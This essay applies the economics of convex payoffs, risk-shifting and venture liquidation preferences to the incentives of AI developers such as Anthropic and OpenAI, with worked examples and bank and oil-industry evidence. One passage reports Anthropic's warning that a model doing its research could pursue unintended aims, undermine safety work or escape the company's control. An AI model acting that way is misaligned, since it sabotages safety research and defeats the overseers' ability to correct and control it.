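# How venture financing and winner-take-all markets reward risk-taking by AI developers

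## What a convex payoff is, and who gains or loses from an AI developer

A convex payoff gives its holder most of the gain from a good outcome and little of the loss from a bad one. Stock options and shares in a company deep in debt both have this shape. Economists have argued since the 1970s that such payoffs encourage people to gamble at someone else's expense. The same worry now applies to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into these companies in the hope of enormous returns, and some of the developers themselves say the technology could do enormous harm. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include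 human extinction* (2026).

### A cautious course and a bold one

Suppose a developer can take one of two courses. The cautious course leaves the company worth $100 million for certain. The bold course leaves it worth either $200 million or nothing, with even odds. Both average $100 million, so whether someone should prefer one to the other depends on what kind of stake they hold in the company.

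Suppose the company owes a lender $80 million and the founders own whatever remains after repayment. The table shows what the lender and the founders receive, in millions of dollars. For comparison, it also includes someone who owns a tenth of a similar company with no debt.

| Holder | Cautious course | Bold course, success | Bold course, failure | Bold course, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
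| Lender with an $80 million loan | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Founders, who own the rest | 20 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| Owner of 10% of a debt-free company | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The bold course triples what the founders can expect, although it creates no extra value at all. Their additional $40 million comes straight from the lender, who shares in the failure but not in the success. A payoff like the lender's is concave: bad outcomes hurt, and very good ones add nothing. The owner of the plain 10% share has no reason to prefer either course, at least if only the average matters to that person. (The founders might even favor a gamble that lowered the company's average value, which is the problem of risk-shifting by indebted firms.)

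The general result behind the table is Jensen's inequality. In words, the average of a convex payoff is at least as large as the payoff from the average outcome. If V is the value of the company and f is the rule that turns this value into a payoff, then for any convex f:

E[f(V)] ≥ f(E[V])

Here E means the probability-weighted average. For the founders, f(V) is V minus 80, or zero if that is negative, and the inequality is 60 ≥ 20. For a concave payoff the inequality reverses, and for the lender it is 40 ≤ 80. For a plain share, f is a straight line and the two sides are equal.

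A convex payoff reliably rewards spreading a given set of outcomes further apart while keeping the average the same, provided the spread reaches the part of the range where the payoff bends. People often shorten this to "convex payoffs reward variance", which is only roughly right. Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around their average, and a convex payoff can be worth more when variance is lower. Take an option that pays whatever the company is worth above $150 million. If the company has a two-thirds chance of being worth $150 million and a one-third chance of being worth nothing, its average value is $100 million and the option never pays. Suppose it instead has an 80% chance of being worth $100 million, a 10% chance of $200 million and a 10% chance of nothing. The average is the same and the variance is less than half as large, but the option now pays $5 million on average.

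### Where convexity comes from, and what it is not

An AI developer's payoffs can bend in this way for three reasons.

A payoff can be convex because of the terms of a financial claim. Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies on behalf of large institutions, usually buy preferred stock with a liquidation preference, which returns their money before the founders receive anything. Broughman and Wansley (2023) point out in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that this makes the founders' ordinary stock similar to an option. Employees' stock options and the fund managers' share of profits also have convex payoffs.

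Another is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Any losses the company cannot pay fall on others, such as lenders, suppliers or strangers it has harmed. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

The last is a prize that goes only to the winner. In this case the bend lies between the company's technical results and its value, so it affects even a company with no debt whose owners all hold plain shares. Imagine that buyers all take the best model and that a rival's model will score 60. A developer sure of scoring 50 earns nothing. A developer with even odds of 30 and 70 has the same average score and wins half the time. (A developer sure of 70 has the opposite interest and should sit tight.)

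Several other things make people choose the bold course, and observers easily take them for convexity.

You can't tell how much risk someone wants from the shape of their payoff alone. Many people would take a certain $20 million over a coin toss for $120 million, even though the toss is worth three times as much on average. The law professors Broughman and Wansley think startup founders are often in this position. Founders' stock is convex, but most of their wealth and working life is tied up in one company, so they avoid gambles. In Broughman and Wansley's model, venture capitalists have to persuade founders to pursue high-risk strategies by offering them job security and an early chance to sell shares. The investors' preferred stock is a concave claim on any single company, but they still want risk because they can spread failures over a portfolio and because one or two huge successes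 produce most of a fund's gains.

Optimism affects what an owner believes about the odds. If the owner of the plain 10% share thinks the bold course has a 70% chance of success, it looks worth $140 million, and that owner will favor it even though the payoff isn't convex. Correcting the odds shows whether optimism or convexity is driving the choice. At even odds, the optimist loses interest, but the founders in the table still want to gamble.

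Impatience is a preference for earlier payoffs. Someone who discounts the future at 15% a year values $100 million due in five years at about $50 million today, and would rather have $60 million in one year. This person would rush out a product to get the earlier sum even if both sums were certain. Much of what looks like recklessness in a race may be impatience.

The most common confusion about startups is mistaking a skewed asset for a convex claim on it. A company with a 1% chance of being worth $10 billion and a 99% chance of being worth nothing has very skewed prospects, but a plain 1% share of it is worth $1 million on average, the same as 1% of a company certain to be worth $100 million. Iconiq, an investment firm, has put more than $6 billion into Anthropic since 2025 and holds a stake worth more than $26 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the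 richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. That large return is not evidence of convexity by itself, because a plain share also quadruples in value when the company does.

### Commercial variance and tail risk

So far the only thing at stake has been money inside the company. Commercial variance is the spread between a developer's triumph and its bankruptcy, and investors enter into it knowingly. Tail risk, in the sense that matters here, is a small probability of a very large loss to the public. ("Small" is a convention. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes.)

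Suppose the bold course also carries a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the company and costs outsiders $50 billion, and that this 1% comes out of the chance of success. The founders' average payoff falls from $60 million to $58.8 million, still far above the $20 million they get from caution. The lender's falls from $40 million to $39.2 million, and the plain shareholder's from $10 million to $9.8 million. The public's expected loss is $500 million, five times the average value of the company, and no one's payoff includes it. If shareholders had to pay for the damage in proportion to their holdings, the owner of 10% would face an expected bill of about $50 million on a stake worth $10 million.

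This example assumes that the bold course brings the risk of an accident. In practice, an incentive to seek commercial variance is an incentive to accept tail risk only when the same decisions raise both, and many decisions do not. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Those contracts could ruin the company if demand disappoints, but they do not by themselves endanger the public. Commercial risk and public risk can also move in opposite directions. Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then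 said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal made Anthropic's business less certain but probably reduced the danger to the public, if it changed that danger at all.

Using AI to build better AI is probably the clearest example of a decision that raises both the commercial stakes and the risk of serious harm. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz interprets this as Anthropic's core business plan and adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also warns investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. It says a model that pursued unintended aims could undermine that work or end up operating outside the company's control.

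We don't know how many of a developer's important decisions look like this one. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes critics who believe that the rewards for speed will always outweigh those for safety, which implies that such decisions are typical. Others told Mills that the threat of civil or criminal liability will keep products safe. Civil liability can do that only up to the amount a company can pay.

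### Who has a stake

Anthropic makes a convenient example, because it has just had to publish the details.

- The seven founders each own about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion in late November, and each sold about $280 million of stock in the listing, by Quiroz-Gutierrez's account. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though the pledge does not bind them legally. A single special share gives them 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to stockholders. That share carries no right to any money, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains, so their control does not rise or fall with their wealth.
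- Employees of startups typically hold shares or stock options alongside their salaries. They have little say over strategy, but they can leave.
- Venture funds own small slices. Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors and none of them holds more than 5%. Most of the money comes from the funds' backers, such as pension funds and university endowments.
- Corporate investors own much more: 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, all of it without votes. Both also rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it. The rent is a fixed sum that Anthropic owes in good times and bad, so on that side of the relationship Amazon and Google stand rather like lenders. Amazon also holds notes that it can exchange for more shares.
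- Public shareholders have owned ordinary voting stock since November, but the founders can outvote them.
- Lenders want repayment and gain nothing from a triumph. Anthropic's debt is $6.2 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*.
- The public has no contract with the company. People benefit from useful products and bear whatever harm the company cannot pay for.

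### How the main developers raise their money in December 2026

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company and some existing holders offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and several chip companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the offer price. Reported valuations differ. Ortutay gives $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, and Quiroz-Gutierrez gives about $1.1 trillion at $85. The lower figure matches the number of existing shares. The higher one probably also counts shares that options and convertible notes may still create. If so, a sizable part of the claims on Anthropic were still option-like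 on the day it listed.

Anthropic's debt is about 0.4% of that $1.5 trillion, whereas the company in the table owed 80% of its value, so gambling at bondholders' expense can hardly be a large motive for Anthropic. Its promise to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years is a heavier burden than its debt, but Anthropic will receive something in return for that spending, unlike when it repays a loan.

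OpenAI is still private and does not plan to list before 2027. In February, it announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that Amazon would invest $50 billion and that Nvidia and SoftBank would invest $30 billion each, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. By early November it had reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). It has since cut the target for its current round from $30 billion to $20 billion and was still struggling to close it at the start of December (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, 2026). It made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, and its annualized revenue has reportedly stayed at about $50 billion for two months (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*,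 2026). A company that burns cash this fast and depends on its next round has more reason than most to want a dramatic success soon.

SpaceXAI is part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, so SpaceX's shareholders and lenders finance it. SpaceX raised about $75 billion when it listed in June. Days later it sought to borrow at least $20 billion for AI data centers, as Dina reported in *SpaceX kicks off its debut investment-grade bond sale* (2026). In October Musk announced another $40 billion of debt to buy AI chips, which he attributed to the company's varied businesses and good credit rating, according to MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026). Not all of this money pays for SpaceX's own models, since it also rents chips to other companies. Lenders still matter much more at SpaceX than at Anthropic.

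*SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips* (Hoffman, 2026) places SpaceX between startups like OpenAI and Anthropic and mature companies like Google and Meta. The mature companies fund AI with profits from their older businesses, or by borrowing against them. A Google shareholder mostly owns a search and advertising business, and would lose little if a model failed. But Google has far more to lose than a startup if a court orders it to pay for a disaster.

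## Risk-shifting: why shareholders can gain from a gamble that lowers a firm's value

The indebted founders in the earlier example gained from a gamble that left their company's average value unchanged. Shareholders can also gain from a gamble that makes the company worth less, provided their lenders lose more than the company does. Economists call this risk-shifting, or asset substitution. The standard account is Jensen and Meckling's *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (1976), in which they ask why nobody runs a large corporation by putting in a tiny amount of money, keeping all the shares and borrowing the rest. They answer that nobody would lend $100 million to an entrepreneur who had put in only $10,000. The entrepreneur would have every reason to pick projects with enormous payoffs and very low odds of success, because they could lose only their $10,000 if the project failed.

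### Shares as a call option on the company

Suppose a company's assets will be worth V on the day its debt falls due, and it owes D. Like the founders in the earlier example, the shareholders receive

max(V − D, 0)

and the lenders receive the smaller of V and D. The two payoffs always add up to V.

Shares in a company with debt have the same payoff as a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the exercise price. A sensible holder uses the option only if the asset is worth more than that. Jensen and Meckling described shareholders as having the right to buy the firm back from its bondholders for the face value of the debt. Shareholders already own the company, but their cash flows are the same as if they held this option.

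The idea came from the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, whose 1973 formula for pricing options can also be used to value the shares of an indebted firm. In *The option pricing model and the risk factor of stock* (1976), Galai and Masulis combined option pricing with the capital asset pricing model, the standard model of how markets price risk. They showed how unexpected changes in a company's assets or financing can affect shareholders and lenders differently when the rules protecting each group from the other are imperfect.

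The option's value rises with volatility because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while their gains have no limit. The table shows this for a company that owes 60 and is worth 100 on average, with the two values in each pair equally likely.

| Possible values of the company | Shareholders' average | Lenders' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 for certain | 40 | 60 |
| 80 or 120 | 40 | 60 |
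| 50 or 150 | 45 | 55 |
| 30 or 170 | 55 | 45 |

If a firm owes its lenders 60, replacing a certain value of 100 with an even chance of 80 or 120 leaves the shareholders' expected payoff unchanged, because the lenders get their 60 either way. The shareholders gain only if the bad outcome is below 60, so that the lenders bear part of the loss.

Real companies have a whole range of possible values, and the Black-Scholes formula handles that case:

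S = V·N(d₁) − D·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(V/D) + (r + σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the value of the shares today, V is the value of the assets today, T is the number of years until the debt is due, and r is the interest rate. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the assets' yearly return, and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If V = 100, D = 60, T = 1 and r = 0, the shares are worth about 40 at a volatility of 20%. At a volatility of 60%, they are worth about 45, and the value of the lenders' claim falls from about 60 to about 55.

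Jensen and Meckling used this formula mainly for intuition, because it takes the company's value as given, and they argued that debt can lead the owners to make choices that lower that value.

### A losing project that shareholders prefer

Suppose the company that owes 60 must choose between two projects. The safe one yields 100. The risky one is equally likely to yield 150 or 30, an average of 90.

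| | Safe project | Risky project, success | Risky project, failure | Risky project, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders | 40 | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Lenders | 60 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Whole company | 100 | 150 | 30 | 90 |

An owner without debt who cared only about averages would turn the risky project down. The indebted shareholders prefer it, because it raises their average payoff from 40 to 45. In Jensen and Meckling's notation, where S is the value of the shares, B the value of the debt and V the value of the company, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the safe and risky projects:

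S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂)

With the numbers above, the lenders lose 15. The project wastes 10 of that, and the shareholders gain the remaining 5.

The lenders lose only if the gamble surprises them. Suppose the owner is raising the money now. Leaving interest aside, lenders who expect the safe project will pay 60 for a promise of 60. If the owner then switches to the gamble, he ends up with 60 in cash and shares worth 45, or 105 in all. Lenders who expect the switch will pay only 45 for the same promise, which leaves the owner with 45 in cash and shares worth 45, or 90 in all. An owner who could credibly promise to take the safe project would have had 100.

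So if lenders' expectations are accurate, the borrower bears the whole loss of 10. That gives borrowers a reason to restrict their own choices. The owner in the example would spend up to 10 on a guarantee that the company will take the safe project, and Jensen and Meckling explained outside audits partly in this way. The argument applies only when whoever stands to lose can set a price in advance. People who never lent the company anything, but whom it might injure, cannot do so.

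### When the gamble is worth taking

Shareholders prefer the risky project only if the company's debt is large relative to its assets, which in this example means more than 50. At a debt of 40, they would get 60 from the safe project and 55 from the risky one, so they would choose the safe one, as an owner without debt would. At a debt of 80, they would get 20 from the safe project and 35 from the risky one. This can happen even in a solvent company. At a debt of 60, shareholders prefer the risky project even though the safe one would repay the lenders in full and leave 40.

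The owners must also be able to choose the project after borrowing, without the lenders seeing or forbidding the choice. If the owners had to choose before borrowing, the lenders would charge more interest for the risky project, and the owners would pick the safe one.

Lastly, the gamble appeals to shareholders only if they have little future profit to lose. The example ends after one round, but most companies hope to continue. Suppose that a company that repays its debt also keeps later profits worth F to its shareholders, and that bankruptcy wipes these profits out. The safe project is now worth 40 + F to shareholders and the risky one 45 + F/2, so they prefer the safe one whenever F is above 10, a tenth of the company's present value. Established businesses usually have more than that to lose, which is probably a large part of why risk-shifting has been hard to find.

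### What restrains borrowers

Lenders can try to protect themselves with covenants, which are conditions in a loan contract, such as limits on dividends or further borrowing. Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants could ever protect lenders completely, because the contract would have to cover nearly everything the company does and the lenders would almost have to run it themselves. Covenants can also lower a company's total value if lenders have enough power to force it into projects that are too safe.

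Short maturities give lenders another kind of control, because a company that has to refinance within months needs lenders who can review its recent conduct and then raise the interest rate or refuse to lend. Reputation has a similar effect over a longer period. Jensen and Meckling noted that an owner who expects to sell more shares and debt later has a reason to treat today's investors well. Managers also have their own reasons for caution, because they may lose their jobs in a bankruptcy even if the gamble was worth taking for shareholders.

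Economists have studied the value of staying in business most closely in banking. Under deposit insurance, the government repays depositors if a bank fails, so they have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money. The bank can therefore keep borrowing cheaply however much risk it takes. But it also has a charter value, or franchise value, which is the profits its owners can expect as long as it survives.

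Limits on expanding across state lines, and in many states on opening branches, long protected American banks from competition. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested the hypothesis that growing competition had reduced banks' charter values and so led them to buy riskier assets and hold less capital. According to Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, Keeley found that charter values fell from the 1950s to the 1970s and argued that this decline encouraged the risk-taking of the 1980s, when an average of almost 100 banks failed each year.

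Demsetz and colleagues examined more than 100 bank holding companies between 1986 and 1994. They estimated franchise value from the gap between the market value of a bank's assets and the cost of replacing them, and measured risk by how much its share price moved from week to week. A bank whose franchise was worth 5% of its assets had about 18% less risk than a similar bank with no franchise value. Banks with more franchise value held more capital and spread their lending more widely, but did not make fewer commercial loans.

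Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, pointed out a problem with measures like these. A falling share price both lowers measured franchise value and tends to raise volatility, so low franchise value could accompany high volatility even if no banker had chosen to take more risk. Demsetz and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring franchise value at the start of each year. Gan's own test used Texas thrifts, savings institutions that specialize in home loans. In 1986 oil prices collapsed and Congress removed tax breaks for real estate. The property crash that followed wiped out the thrifts' current profits, regardless of what each thrift had been doing.

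In theory, thrifts in this position should go to extremes. A thrift should become as safe as it can and wait for better times if its prospects are good, and gamble for survival if they are not. Between 1984 and 1987, the average share of Texas thrifts' assets in direct real estate investment rose from 0.96% to 2.28%, compared with a rise from 0.24% to 0.33% in the rest of the country. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles in Texas widened from 2.55 to 6.40 percentage points. Urban thrifts with lower franchise value were more likely to increase their risk. This result was weaker when Gan measured risk by deposits bought through brokers, and it did not appear among rural thrifts, which the crash seems to have spared.

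This is good evidence that owners are more careful when their firm has a future. Conditions in Texas were close to ideal for gambling. State law let thrifts invest in almost anything, and according to one account that Gan cites, most were not examined at all between 1983 and 1985.

The link between competition and recklessness is less settled. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which stiffer competition can lead banks to choose safer loans, because thinner margins make failure more likely. But the safer lending doesn't fully offset the thinner margins, so banks in the model still become less stable.

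### What indebted companies do in practice

In 1972, Fama and Miller had already given a numerical example similar to Jensen and Meckling's, but they concluded that such conflicts between shareholders and lenders were probably unimportant, because most investments that raise a company's value also make its debts safer. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question. It took a long time for anyone to answer it well, mostly because outsiders can rarely tell how risky a company's projects are before seeing how they turn out.

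Researchers can get around this by studying oil and gas companies. These companies must report how much they spend on exploratory wells, drilled to find new reservoirs, and on development wells, drilled to tap known ones. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje 2015) uses these reports from 184 American companies between 1997 and 2010. About 26% of their exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of development wells. Drilling takes a few months at most, and in 13% of company-years exploration added reserves worth at least ten times what it had cost. A company in financial trouble could therefore hope that exploration would rescue it, so if risk-shifting were common, one would expect to see it in this industry.

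Gilje found the opposite. When leverage (debt relative to the company's value) rose by one standard deviation, the share of investment going to high-risk projects fell by 8.5% of its 32% average, or a little under three percentage points. In the quarter of company-years with the most leverage, the share was 21.6% lower. Companies also cut back on exploration in the years before they declared bankruptcy.

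The causation could run the other way, since a company that plans to drill safely can borrow more. To address this, Gilje used the energy price crashes of 1998 and 2008. Among companies that had started with similar debts, some suffered much more than others simply because they owned a different mix of oil and gas. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% for the harder-hit companies, and from 4% to 18% for the comparison group. The model behind these estimates treats shares as a call option, as Jensen and Meckling did. The companies in greater danger of default reduced the risk of their drilling relative to the others.

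The reduction was largest among companies with short-term debt, bank debt and strict financial covenants. None of the banks' loans explicitly limited exploration, so Gilje suggests that general financial covenants gave the banks indirect influence over what companies drilled.

Andrade and Kaplan's 1998 study of 31 distressed companies also found no unusually risky investments. Rauh found in 2009 that companies took less risk with their pension funds when their financial condition worsened.

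Eisdorfer reached a different conclusion in 2008. Uncertainty normally gives a company a reason to postpone investments it can't undo, but Eisdorfer found that distressed companies invested more when volatility was higher, and that their investments were less valuable as uncertainty increased. That is what one would expect from people gambling with lenders' money. But Eisdorfer had to infer the motive from volatility and total investment, whereas Gilje could see how much money went into each kind of well, so Gilje's evidence seems stronger, at least for the kind of company it covers.

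### Where researchers have found risk-shifting

If covenants, refinancing and reputation keep companies from risk-shifting, it should appear where they are absent. Denes (2017), in *When Do Firms Risk Shift?*, studies a setting where they are mostly absent. Since 1958 the US government has lent money to venture capital funds through its Small Business Investment Company program, at about two dollars for every dollar the fund brings. The interest rate is only slightly above the government's own ten-year borrowing rate, and it doesn't rise if the fund gets into trouble. Funds can invest largely as they like, and because the lender is the government, they have little reason to worry about their reputation in the debt market.

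Denes matched 500 of these funds to 22,789 rounds of investment. When a fund's capital falls too low or it breaks the program's rules, officials transfer it to their Office of Liquidation, but on average it goes on investing for another seven years. Denes compared how investments changed at these distressed funds with how they changed at solvent ones:

- The companies that distressed funds backed had credit scores lower by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and were 26.4% more likely than average to be high credit risks.
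- Their sales growth in the previous year was lower by 16.4% of a standard deviation, and their employment growth by 18.9%.
- They had 0.17 fewer patents, a drop of 24.6% relative to the average.
- Distressed funds were 6.6 percentage points more likely to invest through equity, an increase of 22% relative to the average.

None of this showed up in the two years before the transfer, or in the same way at private funds without government loans, even when the same venture capital firm ran both kinds. Denes found that share prices of publicly traded venture funds rose by 2.4% to 4.3% around the riskier investments of distressed funds. Distressed funds in the government program lost an average of $2.5 million to $8 million.

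The effects on the companies' characteristics are not huge, and something other than risk-shifting could explain part of the pattern. Distressed funds mostly put more money into companies they already owned, and a fund that keeps supporting a struggling company may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Low sales growth and few patents could be signs of a weak company as much as a risky bet. The shareholders' gains are harder to explain this way, because shareholders should not benefit when a fund puts more money into failing companies. On balance, Denes's results look like risk-shifting.

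Companies may also take risks that their lenders aren't monitoring. Chen and Duchin (2019), in *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Risk-Shift?*, studied how 122 companies in the oil industry invested their spare cash after prices crashed in 2014. Companies often report corporate bonds, shares and mortgage-backed securities alongside their cash holdings, and loan covenants generally don't cover them. Among companies with large short-term liabilities, these riskier holdings grew by 51% on average, or about $245 million, and their share of financial assets rose from 21% in 2013 to 33% in 2016. The same companies did not increase their spending on exploratory wells, which is consistent with Gilje's findings.

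Among heavily indebted companies, those with few physical assets to pledge as collateral increased the risky share of their financial assets from 27% to 46%. At those with plenty of physical assets, the share rose from 16% to 21%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Companies that had not hedged against a fall in the oil price also took more risk.

These bets were still small next to the companies themselves, at 4.8% of total assets in 2016 compared with 2.2% in 2013. And the role of short-term debt is a puzzle, because Gilje found the most caution among companies that had a lot of it. The two results can be reconciled if a loan about to fall due makes a company behave well where its lenders can see, and also makes it want a quick win somewhere else. (Chen and Duchin mention the founder of FedEx, who took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas in the early 1970s and won enough to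 keep it flying for another week.)

### Why moderate debt can make a company more careful

The results may conflict partly because studies fit a straight line to a curved relationship. Berg and Heider (2024), in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, surveyed studies of companies outside banking and found that a third linked more debt to more risk, a third linked it to less, and a third found a U-shaped pattern in which risk falls and then rises as debt increases. Their own data showed the U shape, both for listed companies in the United States and for listed and private companies in Europe between 2010 and 2019. Risk, measured by how widely return on assets varied, was about half as high at companies with medium debt as at companies with either a little debt or a lot.

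Their explanation uses only a repeated version of Jensen and Meckling's problem. Consider a company that needs 80 for a project and has 10 of its own, so it borrows 70. A safe project returns 80, and a risky one returns 60 or 100 with even odds. Bankruptcy costs another 10. If the lenders asked for only 70 back, the owner would choose the risky project, because it would yield the owner 15 on average and the safe one only 10. The lenders know this, so they ask for 90. The owner then expects only 5, because the owner now bears the expected cost of bankruptcy.

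One period earlier, the company has assets of 100 and the same debt of 70. If the owner plays safe, the company can borrow cheaply again and the owner's stake stays at 30. If the owner instead gambles on gaining or losing 20, half the time the company grows to 120 and the stake becomes 50. The other half, it shrinks to 80, which is the bad situation just described, and the stake is worth 5. The gamble therefore leaves the owner with an average stake of 27.5, less than the 30 from playing safe, so the owner prefers to play safe. The gamble has the same average return as the safe project, but if it fails, no lender would trust the company.

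A company already in that position has nothing left to preserve, so the original theory applies. A company with very little debt is too far from that position for it to matter. Owners of companies in between can become too careful and turn down a risky project worth more than the safe one.

The model depends on debt that the company has to renew, and Berg and Heider's data only show a correlation. Volatile businesses may choose to borrow little, which would produce the left side of the U for a different reason. The model explains why Gilje's companies might have become more cautious as their debts grew, but it is less able to explain why some stayed cautious right up to bankruptcy. The banks' covenants or the managers' fear of losing their jobs probably mattered more in those cases.

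### When the theory predicts well

The amount of debt alone is a poor guide to whether a company will gamble. A 44% chance of default did not make Gilje's oil companies gamble on exploration, and the same crash in Texas made some thrifts reckless and others more careful. Risk-shifting is likely when a company is deep in debt, its lenders can't or don't monitor it, and its owners have little to lose if it fails. Government loans and insured deposits help to create these conditions because the interest rate doesn't depend on how the borrower uses the money. The theory tends to fail, and often predicts the wrong direction, for an ordinary company that borrows repeatedly from banks, operates openly and expects to be around in ten years.

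Managers' legal duties can also affect how much risk they take. Denes cites a 2012 study by Becker and Strömberg, which found that managers took on fewer risky projects when those duties included considering lenders' interests.

Most of the value of an AI developer like Anthropic lies in profits it hopes to earn later, which resembles the franchise value that made banks careful. The large debts and leases behind data centers are therefore not enough to show that anyone is gambling with lenders' money. But franchise value restrains owners only if the safe course preserves it. In the earlier example, suppose the company has only a one-in-four chance of keeping its future F if it takes the safe project, because a rival will probably overtake it, and a one-in-two chance if it takes the risky one. The safe project is now worth 40 + F/4 and the risky one 45 + F/2, so a larger F strengthens the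 case for gambling.

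## Which claims on an AI developer behave like options

OpenAI and Anthropic raised most of their money by selling shares, or notes that convert into shares, and their debt is small compared with their value. But even without debt, investors' liquidation preferences can make founders' and employees' stock resemble an option when the company's value is within a certain range. How much this affects a developer's choices depends on whether its value is near that range.

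### Preferred and common stock

The preferred stock that American venture investors usually buy is "non-participating". When someone buys the company, the holders either take back what they invested or convert their shares into common stock and take a proportional part of the price. Suppose investors put in L for shares that convert into a fraction a of the company, which has no debt and later sells for V. The preferred holders receive

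P(V) = max[min(V, L), aV]

and the common holders, mostly founders and employees, receive V − P(V).

Say the investors put in $100 million for 25%. If the company sells for less than $100 million, they take everything. Between $100 million and $400 million, they take their $100 million, because a quarter of the price would be less. Above $400 million, they convert to common stock and take a quarter of the price. The preferred payoff therefore rises dollar for dollar up to $100 million, stays flat until $400 million, and then rises by 25 cents for each extra dollar. The common payoff is zero up to $100 million, rises dollar for dollar until $400 million, and then rises by 75 cents for each extra dollar. This makes common stock convex around $100 million and concave around $400 million, and preferred stock the reverse.

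The table shows what each group can expect, in millions of dollars, from three pairs of choices. In each pair, the company is worth the same on average whichever choice it makes.

| Sale price | Common holders' average | Preferred holders' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 for certain | 50 | 100 |
| 300 or nothing, even odds | 100 | 50 |
| 300 for certain | 200 | 100 |
| 500 or 100, even odds | 187.5 | 112.5 |
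| 4,000 for certain | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 8,000 or nothing, even odds | 3,000 | 1,000 |

At 150, the common holders double their expected payoff by gambling, entirely at the preferred holders' expense. People usually have this case in mind when they compare founders' stock to an option with the preference as its exercise price, as Broughman and Wansley do. At 300, the common holders would rather sell now. The preferred holders get 100 whether the company sells for 300 or for 100, so they risk nothing by gambling and might gain from a higher price.

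At 4,000, both groups are indifferent to the gamble if they care only about averages. This is exactly true only because failure leaves nothing for the preferred holders to claim first. If the failed company could still sell for 100, and success brought 7,900 so that the average stayed the same, the preferred holders would expect 1,037.5 and the common holders 2,962.5. In a very valuable company, then, the preference gives investors a little protection against failure, which may make them, but not the founders, more willing to gamble.

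Some investors get "participating" preferred stock, which pays back their investment (L) and then also gives them a share (a) of the rest. If the company sells for V, common holders receive (1 − a) · max(V − L, 0), which is a fraction of a call option. They receive less in a middling sale than they would if the preferred stock were non-participating, but their payoff is still a straight line once the price is above L.

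### The preference at Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations

Anthropic's last large private round had terms like those in the example. According to Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, investors bought $41.29 billion of its Series H-1 preferred stock in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. The preference was one times the investment, the stock was non-participating, and each share converted into one common share. Its 6% dividend was non-cumulative, so skipped dividends would not add to what investors could claim later.

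Forge Global puts Anthropic's total funding at $118 billion. Even if all of that money had carried the same preference, the preference would have equaled only 12% of the company's value, compared with two-thirds of the price in the example's $150 million sale.

Averages hide the fact that the newest investors always start close to the point where their payoff bends. Those who had just invested at a $965 billion valuation would have preferred repayment to conversion after any fall in value. Suppose a buyer had then offered half as much, $482.5 billion, and only the Series H-1 investors had chosen repayment. They would have received $41.3 billion instead of about $20.6 billion, leaving $441.2 billion for everyone else. With an even chance of $965 billion or nothing, everyone else would have expected $461.9 billion. The preference would therefore have given them only a weak reason to gamble.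 The gamble would have been worth less than 5% more to them than the sale, whereas in the small company it doubled the common holders' payoff.

Preferences also tend to disappear. American venture investors normally agree in advance that their preferred stock will become common stock if the company lists publicly on good enough terms. They can lose the preference earlier under a "pay-to-play" clause, which converts the preferred stock of investors who don't put enough into later rounds. The National Venture Capital Association's model charter, *Certificate of Incorporation*, includes a sample clause.

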